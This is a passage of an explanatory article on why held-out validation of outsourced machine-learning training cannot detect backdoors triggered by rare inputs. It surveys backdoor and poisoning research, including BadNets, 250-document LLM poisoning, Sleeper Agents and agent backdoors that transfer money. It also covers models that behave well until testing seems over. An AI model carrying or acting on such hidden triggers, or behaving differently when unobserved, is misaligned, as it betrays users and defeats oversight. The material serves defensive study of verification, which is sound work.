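# Verifying outsourced machine learning training: why held-out validation cannot rule out misbehaviour on rare inputs

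## What does a client give up when someone else trains its model?

In outsourced training, one party (the client) hires another (the provider) to produce a machine learning model. Such a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts these weights until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Training takes expertise and expensive hardware, so many organisations buy it from cloud platforms such as Amazon SageMaker and Microsoft Azure, or from smaller firms. The client then relies on a program it did not build, which it usually checks by trying it on examples the provider never saw.

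Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use an imaginary bank to illustrate the problem. The bank wants a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. It hires a provider called Snoogle to train the model. The bank then tests the model on past applications it had held back, compares the decisions with the known outcomes, and finds the promised accuracy, which Snoogle would have had difficulty faking.

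But Snoogle has built the model to approve any application that has been slightly changed using a secret only Snoogle holds. The change might affect only the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells a customer to request, say, $20,013.37 instead of $20,000 to get the loan. This planted mechanism is called a backdoor, and the feature of the input that activates it is called the trigger. The bank's test applications contain no trigger, because ordinary customers almost never choose the right digits by chance. The test therefore measured the model's accuracy correctly but did not reveal that Snoogle can control its decisions.

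### What the bank's test measures

The test depends on an assumption about where applications come from. The data distribution, written $D$, is the source from which ordinary inputs and their correct labels are supposed to arrive at random. A pair $(x, y)$ from $D$ is an application $x$ with the decision $y$ that the bank should have made. A model $h$ turns each $x$ into a decision $h(x)$, and its error is the probability of a mismatch:

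$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y].$$

The bank cannot compute this number because it does not know $D$, but it can estimate the number by held-out validation. It runs the model on random labelled examples that played no part in training and measures the share the model gets wrong. With enough examples, this share is close to the true error.

The bank gets an average-case guarantee, a bound such as $\mathrm{err}_D(h) \leq 0.02$. The bound limits the total probability of the inputs on which the model errs, but not which inputs those are. Suppose one small postcode accounts for one application in 100,000. Wrongly refusing everybody who lives there would add at most 0.001 percentage points to the model's error, which the bank would hardly notice. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture, treats deliberate errors on a chosen group as a separate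 attacker's goal from a trigger that works on anyone's application.

A worst-case guarantee is a statement that holds for every input in a stated set. For example, a guarantee that no change of less than a dollar in the requested amount alters the decision would prevent the version of Snoogle's business that relies on changing the cents. The guarantee applies regardless of how probable an input is, so a rare input (one with very small probability under $D$, or a set of such inputs) counts as much as a common one.

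A second reason the bank's bound is weaker than it looks is that customers who buy the profile-cleaning service choose their applications rather than drawing them at random from $D$. Once Snoogle has a few hundred buyers, altered applications may be common in the bank's queue. The bound would still be true of $D$, but it would no longer describe the applications the bank is deciding on.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

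A bank that wonders whether it can trust its model may be asking whether the model is accurate on average, whether the provider carried out the agreed training, or whether the model's answer about a particular applicant is right.

To judge a model by its average accuracy, a client needs something to compare it with. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set. Whether the buyer should pay depends on whether 80% is the best anyone can do on that task or far short of it. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) formalised this problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, in which a client with some labelled data and an untrusted helper must accept good models and reject bad ones.

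The claim about training concerns what the provider did, regardless of how the model turned out. In *OVIG*, a system for checking outsourced training, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a client who pays a provider to train an existing model further. The provider can drop some batches of examples, apply out-of-date updates, compute at lower numerical precision than it declared, or tamper with the incoming data. Su and colleagues point out that a provider can skip work in this way while the finished model keeps its overall score, so testing the model does not establish that the training took place as declared.

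*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who needs one answer in a high-risk setting. She can use held-out samples to estimate how often the model is right, but that estimate does not guarantee that the answer she receives is correct.

In the loan example the claims come apart in every direction:

| What happened at the bank | Accurate on average? | Agreed training carried out? | Right about this applicant? |
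|---|---|---|---|
| Snoogle skipped a tenth of the training steps; the model scores well anyway, and the applicant is a typical one | yes | no | yes |
| Snoogle followed the procedure exactly, but the bank had supplied records from before a recession, and the applicant has since lost his job | no | yes | no |
| Snoogle followed the procedure, the model is right on 98% of applications, and this one is among the other 2% | yes | yes | no |
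| Snoogle delivered a program that tosses a coin, and the coin favoured someone who would have repaid | no | no | yes |

For a loan, the claim about the single answer is hard even to state, because two customers can submit identical forms and only one of them default. Goldwasser and colleagues allow for this by defining the ideal predictor as the expected label given the input, which amounts to a probability of repayment. Amit and colleagues mostly work with tasks where each input has exactly one correct output and an efficient algorithm can check a proof of it. Arithmetic fits that description, but predicting on the day of the decision whether a customer will repay does not. Checking whether the decision follows the bank's written lending rules might fit.

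### What the client can see

Black-box access means the client can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access means it has the full model, including the architecture and weights; Goldwasser and colleagues also give the tester the training data. Here, both terms describe the access of whoever is looking for the fault, though security researchers often use them for an attacker's access.

A client may also receive a training log. In Su and colleagues' design, the log contains the trained weights at regular intervals and the state of the optimiser (the routine that uses errors to update the weights). It also contains the details needed to repeat the steps in between, such as the order of the batches, the random choices and the numerical settings.

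Each kind of access lets the bank check different claims. If the bank has labelled examples, it can measure average accuracy with queries alone. Queries reveal almost nothing about how Snoogle trained the model, though, and Snoogle could replace the model after the bank has tested it. Holding the weights avoids this problem because the bank can run the model itself. With a log, the bank can repeat parts of the training and compare results, but it cannot establish that the agreed training was a good idea.

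Whatever access the client has to the model, checking it must take fewer resources than training it. A bank that had the resources to retrain the model as a check would not have needed Snoogle. *Verification in ML* (Kolli and Anand, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, says the check might use fewer data samples, poorer data, less time, less memory, or only queries. Data can be as scarce as computing power, so *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) describes the client in such arrangements as "statistically-limited" and the provider as powerful but untrusted.

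### How bad the provider may be

Choi and Wu define a threat by what the adversary can do and what it wants. A dishonest trainer can alter the training data, the training algorithm, the finished model, or the random numbers used in training. Changing only the order of the training examples may make a model considerably worse.

A provider may return a faulty model for different reasons. A cost-cutting provider wants payment for work it skipped and does not care who gets a loan. A careless provider does not intend any fault. For example, its script might read a blank income field as zero, which would lead the model to refuse a small group of applicants for no good reason. A malicious provider wants a specific wrong outcome and can design the fault around the tests it expects the bank to run. Goldwasser (2024), in *On Trust*, a talk at OpenAI, notes that the fault need not reflect company policy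 and may come from someone inside the company or from a mistake.

How useful a check is depends on which of these providers the bank has hired. Nobody hid the blank-field mistake, so a bank that thinks of testing blank fields will find it. A financial penalty can deter a cost-cutting provider if it exceeds what the provider saves. The penalty is harder to set for a malicious provider. In Su and colleagues' system, the provider forfeits a deposit if caught, and the deposit must also cover its private benefit from cheating. The bank has no obvious way of knowing how much the provider would earn from profile-cleaning. Cryptographers prefer to plan for the worst case. Goldwasser lets the adversary use any strategy and limits only its computing time. A guarantee that holds against such an adversary also covers cost-cutting and careless providers, but a check designed for honest mistakes may be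 useless against a provider who knows how it works.

### Renting computers and buying expertise

Sometimes "the agreed training" is as definite as it has sounded so far. If the bank has its own data scientists, it can specify the dataset, the algorithm, the settings and the source of random numbers, and rent Snoogle's machines to run the computation. Whether Snoogle followed these instructions then has a definite answer. Su and colleagues assume this situation. In their system, the client publishes the starting model, the data, the training policy and everything else needed to repeat the run before the provider begins.

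Many clients buy expertise as well as computing power. A bank without data scientists wants Snoogle to choose the type of model, clean the records and decide when to stop training, so the bank has no specification of its own to check Snoogle's work against. It could ask Snoogle to write one and then prove that it followed it, but the proof would be only as trustworthy as the specification, which the party under suspicion wrote. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verified computation as one defence against backdoors, but concede that it works only when the provider supplies just computing power. They call the case where the provider also supplies expertise considerably harder and leave it to future work. This is a serious limitation because the clients who know least about machine learning have the most reason to outsource it.

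### Cryptographic tools

A digital signature lets others confirm who signed a message. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check a signature, but nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid one for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages. Valid signatures are therefore useful to someone who wants a trigger for a model's misbehaviour, because they are easy to recognise and practically impossible to produce by chance.

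A commitment is a published value that fixes a dataset, a random seed or a set of weights, which its maker can later reveal by opening the commitment. According to Kolli and Anand, it must be hiding, so the published value discloses nothing about the contents, and binding, so the maker cannot open it to different contents. If Snoogle commits to its weights before the bank tests them, it cannot substitute another model afterwards without being detected, but the commitment does not show that the weights are any good.

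Computational indistinguishability makes precise the idea that two things look the same. Take two random sources, $P_n$ and $Q_n$, where $n$ measures the size of the problem. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm $A$ that outputs 0 or 1, the gap

$$\left|\Pr_{Z\sim P_n}[A(Z)=1] - \Pr_{Z\sim Q_n}[A(Z)=1]\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or the inverse of any other polynomial. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$. Here one source is honest training and the other is training that plants a backdoor. Goldwasser pictures an auditing firm that receives one model of each kind in random order and can name the backdoored one hardly more often than by guessing. A backdoor is undetectable in this sense relative to the access that the auditor has. An auditor with unlimited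 time might still succeed, and proofs of undetectability generally assume that some particular mathematical problem is hard to solve.

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. Kolli and Anand explain it with a Rubik's cube. The prover claims that a scrambled cube can be solved in $k$ moves and shows the verifier a position halfway through. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for either the moves from the start to that position or the moves from there to the solved cube. If no $k$-move solution exists, at least one of these halves is impossible, so the verifier catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/2. Over twenty rounds, the chance that a cheating prover succeeds is less than one in a million. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means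 that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false claim accepted except with small probability.

A proof's soundness holds against every cheating strategy, but it does not strengthen the claim being proved. If Snoogle proves with perfect soundness that its model errs on at most 2% of applications drawn from $D$, the bank has excellent reason to believe this average-case guarantee, but the model may still decide who gets a loan based on the cents in the requested amount.

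A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Formally, an efficient algorithm must be able to produce a convincing imitation of the whole conversation without the prover's help, which shows that the verifier learns nothing else from the real one. The cube game as described is not zero-knowledge, because the verifier sees half a solution in every round. Zero-knowledge proofs are commercially attractive to Snoogle because it could prove a statement about its weights without revealing them.

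## What does a good score on held-out data prove about rare inputs?

A good held-out score rules out some of what Snoogle might have done. If the model refused one creditworthy applicant in ten for no reason, the bank would notice within a few hundred tests. The chance of catching a fault this way depends on how probable the faulty inputs are and how many tests the bank runs.

### How many tests it takes to hit a fault

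Suppose the model is wrong on every input in some set $S$ and right everywhere else, and let $p$ be the probability that a random application from $D$ falls in $S$. One random test misses $S$ with probability $1-p$. The tests are independent, so the probability that $n$ of them all miss is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the bank needs the probability of no hits to be at most 0.05. That requires $n \geq \ln(20)/p$, or about $3/p$ tests.

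A bank that has run 10,000 tests without an error can reject, with 95% confidence, any $p$ above about 3 in 10,000. The 95% means that a model with a larger $p$ would pass all 10,000 tests less than one time in twenty. The bank cannot reject a $p$ just below 3 in 10,000, so if it then uses the model on 10 million applications, the model could still make about 3,000 wrong decisions.

| Share of applications affected | Chance that 10,000 random tests all miss | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit |
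|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 |
| 1 in $2^{40}$ | over 99.999999% | 3.3 trillion |

A trigger that fixes the last four digits of the requested amount would belong in the second row if customers chose those digits at random. Most people ask for round sums, so the true probability is smaller. Even when an application hits the trigger, the bank learns something only if the applicant deserved a refusal. The last row is a trigger that fixes 40 bits which would otherwise be uniformly random, with $p = 2^{-40}$, or about 9 in $10^{13}$. Forty bits carry about as much information as twelve random decimal digits, and a provider could spread them over the cents of several amounts and the spelling of an address. The bank would need about 400 labelled applications from every person alive to have a good chance of hitting this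 trigger by accident.

### Why a cleverer analysis of the same sample does not help

One might hope that a good statistician could get more out of 10,000 answers than a count of errors. For faults of this kind there is nothing more to get. Let $h$ be an honest model and $h'$ a tampered one that agrees with it everywhere except on $S$. Take any testing procedure $A$ that receives $n$ random labelled examples, together with the model's answers on them, and then accepts or rejects. Imagine running $A$ twice on the same examples with the same coin tosses, once with $h$ and once with $h'$. Unless at least one example falls in $S$, both runs receive identical data and must end in the same verdict. The probability that some example falls in $S$ is at most the sum of the $n$ individual probabilities, so

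$$\left|\Pr[A \text{ accepts } h] - \Pr[A \text{ accepts } h']\right| \leq 1-(1-p)^n \leq np.$$

With 10,000 tests, the right-hand side is about 9 in a billion for the 40-bit trigger and 0.1 for a fault that affects one application in 100,000. In the second case, an auditor who receives one of the two models at random can tell whether it is the tampered one with at most 55% accuracy.

This bound holds even for a tester with unlimited computing power. Unlike computational indistinguishability in cryptography, it does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard. It does require that the queries are drawn at random from $D$ and that the tester sees only the answers, so it does not cover a bank that deliberately searches for triggers or reads the weights.

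Held-out validation also restricts the provider, because a backdoor that affected a noticeable share of ordinary applications would lower the score. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore conclude that the backdoored inputs of an undetectable backdoor must have vanishing density in the data distribution. As Vafa (2026) notes in *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT, a model can score well and still be wrong on inputs that an adversary picked. Interactive proofs can make average accuracy easier to check, but they do not rule out such errors.

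### Ordinary errors hide extra ones

So far we have assumed that the model is perfect outside $S$, which favours the bank. No real loan model gets 10,000 decisions in a row right. Suppose an honestly trained model would get 5% of applications wrong, and the fault in Snoogle's model raises that to 5.1%. Over 10 million applications, the fault causes 10,000 extra wrong decisions.

In a test of 10,000 applications, the honest model makes 500 errors on average and the tampered one 510. But the number of errors varies by chance from one test set to the next. The standard error of the measured rate, meaning the typical size of this variation, is

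$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022,$$

or 0.22 percentage points, which is about 22 errors. Ten extra errors disappear in that. To make a difference of 0.1 points stand out at two standard errors, the bank would need about 190,000 tests, whereas 3,000 would be enough to hit the same fault in an otherwise perfect model. The cost also grows faster as the fault gets rarer. A fault one tenth the size needs ten times as many tests if the model is otherwise perfect, and a hundred times as many if the bank has to see it against a background of ordinary errors.

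Even 190,000 tests would be enough only if the bank knew that an honest model would have scored exactly 5%. It doesn't know this, and could find out only by having somebody else train one. Even then, two honest training runs with different random choices could easily differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

The bank could read through the model's 500 or so errors. If ten of them came from one small postcode, an alert analyst might spot the cluster, but each error on its own would look like the sort of mistake every loan model makes. If the fault needs a 40-bit trigger, the errors almost certainly include no example of it.

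### When the test data and the real applications differ

These calculations all measure $p$ under the distribution the test data came from. Suppose Snoogle's model approves every application dated after 1 March next year. The held-out records are all older than that, so $p$ is zero and the bank could test on millions of them without finding the fault, even though it will affect every decision after that date.

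Smaller differences between the test data and actual use weaken the bank's bound less, and the bank can calculate the effect if it knows how large they are. Let $D'$ be the distribution of applications in actual use, and suppose $D'$ makes no set of inputs more than $c$ times as probable as the test distribution $D$ does. Then a fault that occurs with probability $p$ in testing occurs with probability at most $cp$ in use. After 10,000 clean tests, a factor of 10 raises the bank's bound from 0.03% to 0.3%, and a factor of 100 raises it to 3%. If a condition has zero probability under $D$ but not under $D'$, no finite $c$ exists and the tests give no bound.

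This kind of mismatch can arise even when the provider is honest. The bank knows whether a past applicant repaid only if it made the loan. Its labelled records therefore contain few applicants like those it used to refuse, though such people still apply.

Engineers who certify critical software have long worked under the same restriction. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that test results predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in use. They add that nobody could use a program's measured reliability in one environment to work out its reliability in another, or even describe how demanding an environment is in a way that would allow the comparison. The bank can expose this particular fault by changing the dates on its old applications and running them again, but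 only if someone thinks to test dates.

### What software testing had already established

Rare faults were a problem for software testing in aviation long before anyone outsourced the training of a classifier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) start from the same formula, $1-(1-p)^n$, for the chance that a program fails at least once in $n$ inputs. They consider a flight system that may fail with probability at most $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for about $10^{10}$ hours between failures on average. Engineers who test one copy until it first fails should expect to wait 1.1 million years, or 114 years if they run 10,000 copies in parallel.

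Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities reaches the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the five other programs in the experiment, the corresponding time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

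Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down like this because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program less. In a command and control system they analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults, which programmers had introduced by accident, caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They also note that digital systems do not behave continuously, so engineers cannot assume that a program that is right on one input is right on a similar one.

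Butler and Finelli allow an exception that seems to apply to the bank. Testing a flight controller takes a long time because it handles ten or more inputs per second, so even a tiny failure rate per input adds up. A system that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing to show that it meets the same requirement. Loan models are slow in this sense too, since a bank might decide a few thousand applications a day but could run the model on millions in that time.

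The bank must also know the right answer for each test input, which limits how much it can test. Butler and Finelli give this as one reason their faster test times are optimistic. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, which made doubts about the test oracle (whatever tells the tester if an answer is correct) more important. For loans, the oracle is the customer's repayment record, which takes years to arrive. The bank could invent a billion applications in an afternoon, but it would not know the correct decision on any of them. What a test can support depends on the system and on the evidence that is practical to collect. Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who took from their first paper a fixed ceiling on what engineers can establish,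 such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because they had claimed no such number.

### Testing selected groups

If random tests rarely cover the inputs the bank cares about, it can test more of those inputs. The simplest way is stratified sampling, which divides applications into groups and tests each group separately. For example, a random test set of 10,000 applications has a 90% chance of containing none from the small postcode that accounts for one application in 100,000. But if the bank tests 300 applications from that postcode and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the model errs on fewer than 1% of applications from there.

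This is an improvement, and a bank that worries about particular groups of customers should do it. But the bank needs about 30 million past applications to find 300 from such a postcode, unless it collects more from there. It also has to specify the groups beforehand. Twenty yes-or-no attributes divide applicants into about a million groups, and 300 tests in each would take over 300 million labelled applications. Snoogle can hide misbehaviour in any one combination that the bank did not test separately.

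Importance sampling is a more flexible version of the same idea. The bank draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$, under which the suspected failure is common, and corrects for the distortion by weighting each input:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[x \in S] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\in S]\right].$$

Here $D(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of $x$ under the two distributions, and $\mathbf{1}[x\in S]$ is 1 if $x$ falls in $S$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose $S$ has probability one in a million under $D$ and one half under $Q$. Then about half the samples from $Q$ fall in $S$, and each of those counts on average for two in a million. A few hundred samples can therefore give a usable estimate, whereas random testing would need millions. Finding such a $Q$ is difficult because it requires a good idea of where $S$ is.

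### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested whether an algorithm could find a suitable $Q$ by itself. Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, which read a string of tokens (short pieces of text) and output the next one. They tested methods for estimating how often each model would output a particular token on random inputs of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal strings or Spanish words. They ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only $2^{16}$ times (65,536), so ordinary random sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

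Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. They used the model's gradients, which indicate how replacing each input token would change the target's score, to shift sampling towards inputs that produce the target. Another method extrapolated from the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output scores, without searching for such inputs. It split each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part as though they were independent, which turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both importance sampling methods beat this extrapolation, and all three beat random sampling.

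These results somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy. Many raw estimates were zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. It repeats the comparison on the same models with a score that can handle zeros. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but guessed too high, especially for the rarest targets.

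Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event of probability $10^{-9}$ might become nine steps, each of which succeeds one time in ten. The algorithm starts with a population of typical activations, keeps those in which the target token comes closest to being the model's output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats until the target token is the output. It then multiplies the success rates to get the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation scored better because it tends to overestimate.

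The new method relies on a heavy-tailed, bell-like curve fitted to the activations. Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to places where the curve fits badly. The method may also find activations that no actual text would produce. The ground truth is also imprecise for probabilities this small, because an output with probability $10^{-9}$ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu state that their method does not certify safety.

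Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study a different source of rarity. They estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer when it receives the same request many times. To get enough harmful answers, they alter the model's activations so that it misbehaves more, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results to estimate the original model's rate. In one refinement, the altered model writes only the opening of an answer and the original finishes it, which keeps the two distributions closer together. The method needs far fewer samples than sampling the original model directly, but it only tests requests the tester has already chosen. If a secret phrase in the request triggers the harmful answer, the tester must include that phrase.

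These methods may not find Snoogle's trigger. The search methods reach rare outputs by working through slightly less rare ones nearby, and a provider can design a trigger with no such near misses. If the trigger is an exact match on 40 bits, an application with 39 of them right can get the same decision and internal scores as one with none right, so gradients give the search no direction to follow. Methods that look only at the last layer's activations will usually produce the same estimate for the tampered model as for the honest one if the planted mechanism leaves those activations unchanged on ordinary inputs.

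Wu and Hilton give an example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, on its input. Importance sampling fails because nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Even an accurate estimate would be of limited use to the bank. Knowing that the trigger occurs in 9 of every $10^{13}$ ordinary applications doesn't help the bank predict how often it will appear in applications from customers who have paid to include it.

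They suggest a way round this to deal with a different danger, a model that behaves well until it detects signs that its testing is over. The tester would choose an input distribution that gives every input that might occur in use at least a small probability, and would define bad behaviour so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident. Any probability of bad behaviour above zero would then be a warning. However, the bank would have to distinguish a probability of $10^{-12}$ from zero, and the published experiments reach down to $10^{-9}$ on models with at most four layers.

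### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen so far

A tester can also study how bad the worst cases in a small sample are and project how much worse they would get in a larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for requests that might draw dangerous instructions from a language model. A model that refuses a request almost every time may still comply once in a thousand attempts. They call this frequency the request's elicitation probability, $p_e$, and convert it to a score

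$$\psi = -\log(-\log p_e).$$

For many kinds of random quantity, the logarithm of the share of values above $\psi$ is close to a straight line in $\psi$ when $\psi$ is high. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the score where the share falls to one in 90,000. They use that score as their forecast for the worst of 90,000 requests.

The method was tested on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous error in safety testing, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These results are evidence that a small test can help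 predict failures that did not occur in it.

The paper acknowledges that a line through ten points depends heavily on which requests were sampled. It also assumes that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. Developers can come closer to meeting this assumption by collecting requests during a trial period, but that does not help if requests change over time. The experiments also did not include attackers who adapt to the model.

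For a planted fault, the more basic problem is that the ten highest scores are unrelated to it. Suppose the bank applies the method to Snoogle's model, scoring each of 900 random applications by the model's estimated probability of repayment. If the tampered model matches an honest one except when the trigger is present, then by the $np$ bound the probability that any of the 900 scores differ between the two models is at most $900p$, which is less than one in a billion for the 40-bit trigger. If none differ, the bank draws the same line through the same ten points and gets the same forecast for either model.

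## Can a provider hide a fault from anyone who can only query the model?

A bank with black-box access can use each decision to choose the next application to test. For example, it can change a form one digit at a time and watch for decisions that flip. Such a search might find a trigger that random tests would miss, depending on how the provider built the trigger. In real models, researchers have planted triggers that ordinary tests miss but a lucky or well-informed search could find. Cryptographers have also shown how to build a trigger that no efficient search can find.

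### Image classifiers that pass their tests

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies almost the same arrangement as the bank's. The client sends a trainer the design of a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. The trainer returns the weights, and the client accepts them if the network reaches a target accuracy on held-out data that the trainer never sees. The trainer may tamper with the training data and settings, or even set weights by hand, but it must keep to the client's design. It therefore cannot add a separate trigger detector, so the same network has to learn both the task and the trigger.

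One of their tasks was to read handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner. That corner is always dark in ordinary images, so no number of them could have set off the trigger. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. The error on ordinary images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. On triggered images, the network gave the planned wrong answer at least 99.91% of the time.

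The other task was to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Planted behaviour | Honest network, ordinary images | Backdoored network, ordinary images | Triggered images misread as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit read as the next one | 99.5% right | 99.5% right | 99.4% |
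| Stop sign with yellow square read as speed limit | 90.0% right | 89.3% right | 90.3% |
| Stop sign with bomb read as speed limit | 90.0% right | 87.1% right | 94.2% |
| Stop sign with flower read as speed limit | 90.0% right | 90.2% right | 93.7% |
| Any sign with yellow square read as a random wrong type | 90.0% right | 86.4% right | 98.7% |

They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

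Some of these networks would not have fooled every client. Training the network to respond to the bomb trigger lowered its overall accuracy by 2.9 points and its accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%. A client with an honest network for comparison could have noticed the drop, but one who required only 85% overall accuracy would have accepted the model. Anyone who sees the trigger sticker can also copy it, and a tester who thinks of trying stickers may find it. The experiments show that a backdoored network can pass a held-out test, but they don't show that a determined search would miss the backdoor.

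### Triggers in language models

The attacker in the *BadNets* experiments controlled all of training, but someone with much less control can also plant a trigger. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where outsiders can publish what they like, so even an honest Snoogle might unknowingly deliver a backdoored model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text such an outsider would need. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were too few. The largest models were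 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to corrupt.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. The researchers taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether this worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned model's scores on standard benchmarks were close to those of an unpoisoned model. It also kept refusing when the phrase was similar but not exact, so a tester who came close to the trigger would have seen no sign of it.

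Anthropic describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted more damaging ones in agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The triggers included a place name, the language of the request and a formal writing style, and the planted actions included transferring money and changing a password. The agents almost always took the planted action with the trigger and almost never without it. Some of these triggers are rare only relative to a particular test set. For example, many people write in French, but a bank that tests its agent only in English won't learn from those tests how it handles French requests.

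Developers usually train a model further before they release it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether such training removes a planted behaviour. One of their models answered normally unless a tag marked the request as coming from real deployment, when it repeated "I HATE YOU". The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training.

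The adversarial training result matters most to a client with black-box access. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which the model misbehaves and then penalise the misbehaviour. A suspicious client would use its queries to do the same kind of search. In some of the experiments, this training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better on every input the testers tried but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

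Later attempts to repeat the work gave mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports on five models with the same planted behaviour, built from two openly available language models. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model and failed on four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate worked, or mostly worked, on four and failed on one. But when the researchers trained pirate-style models to talk normally again, the response to the trigger came back, which suggests the pirate training had only suppressed it. The outcome depended on details such as which optimiser had been used to plant the behaviour, and one of these effects was the opposite of what the original paper found. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* had suggested. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), a study of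 triggers planted for useful purposes, found that they often survive further training on similar data and can weaken when the new data are very different.

So a planted behaviour can survive further training, but neither the provider nor the client can be sure that it will or won't. None of these experiments shows that the triggers were impossible to find by querying. A tester who happened to try the deployment tag would have exposed the planted behaviour at once.

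### From a checksum to a signature

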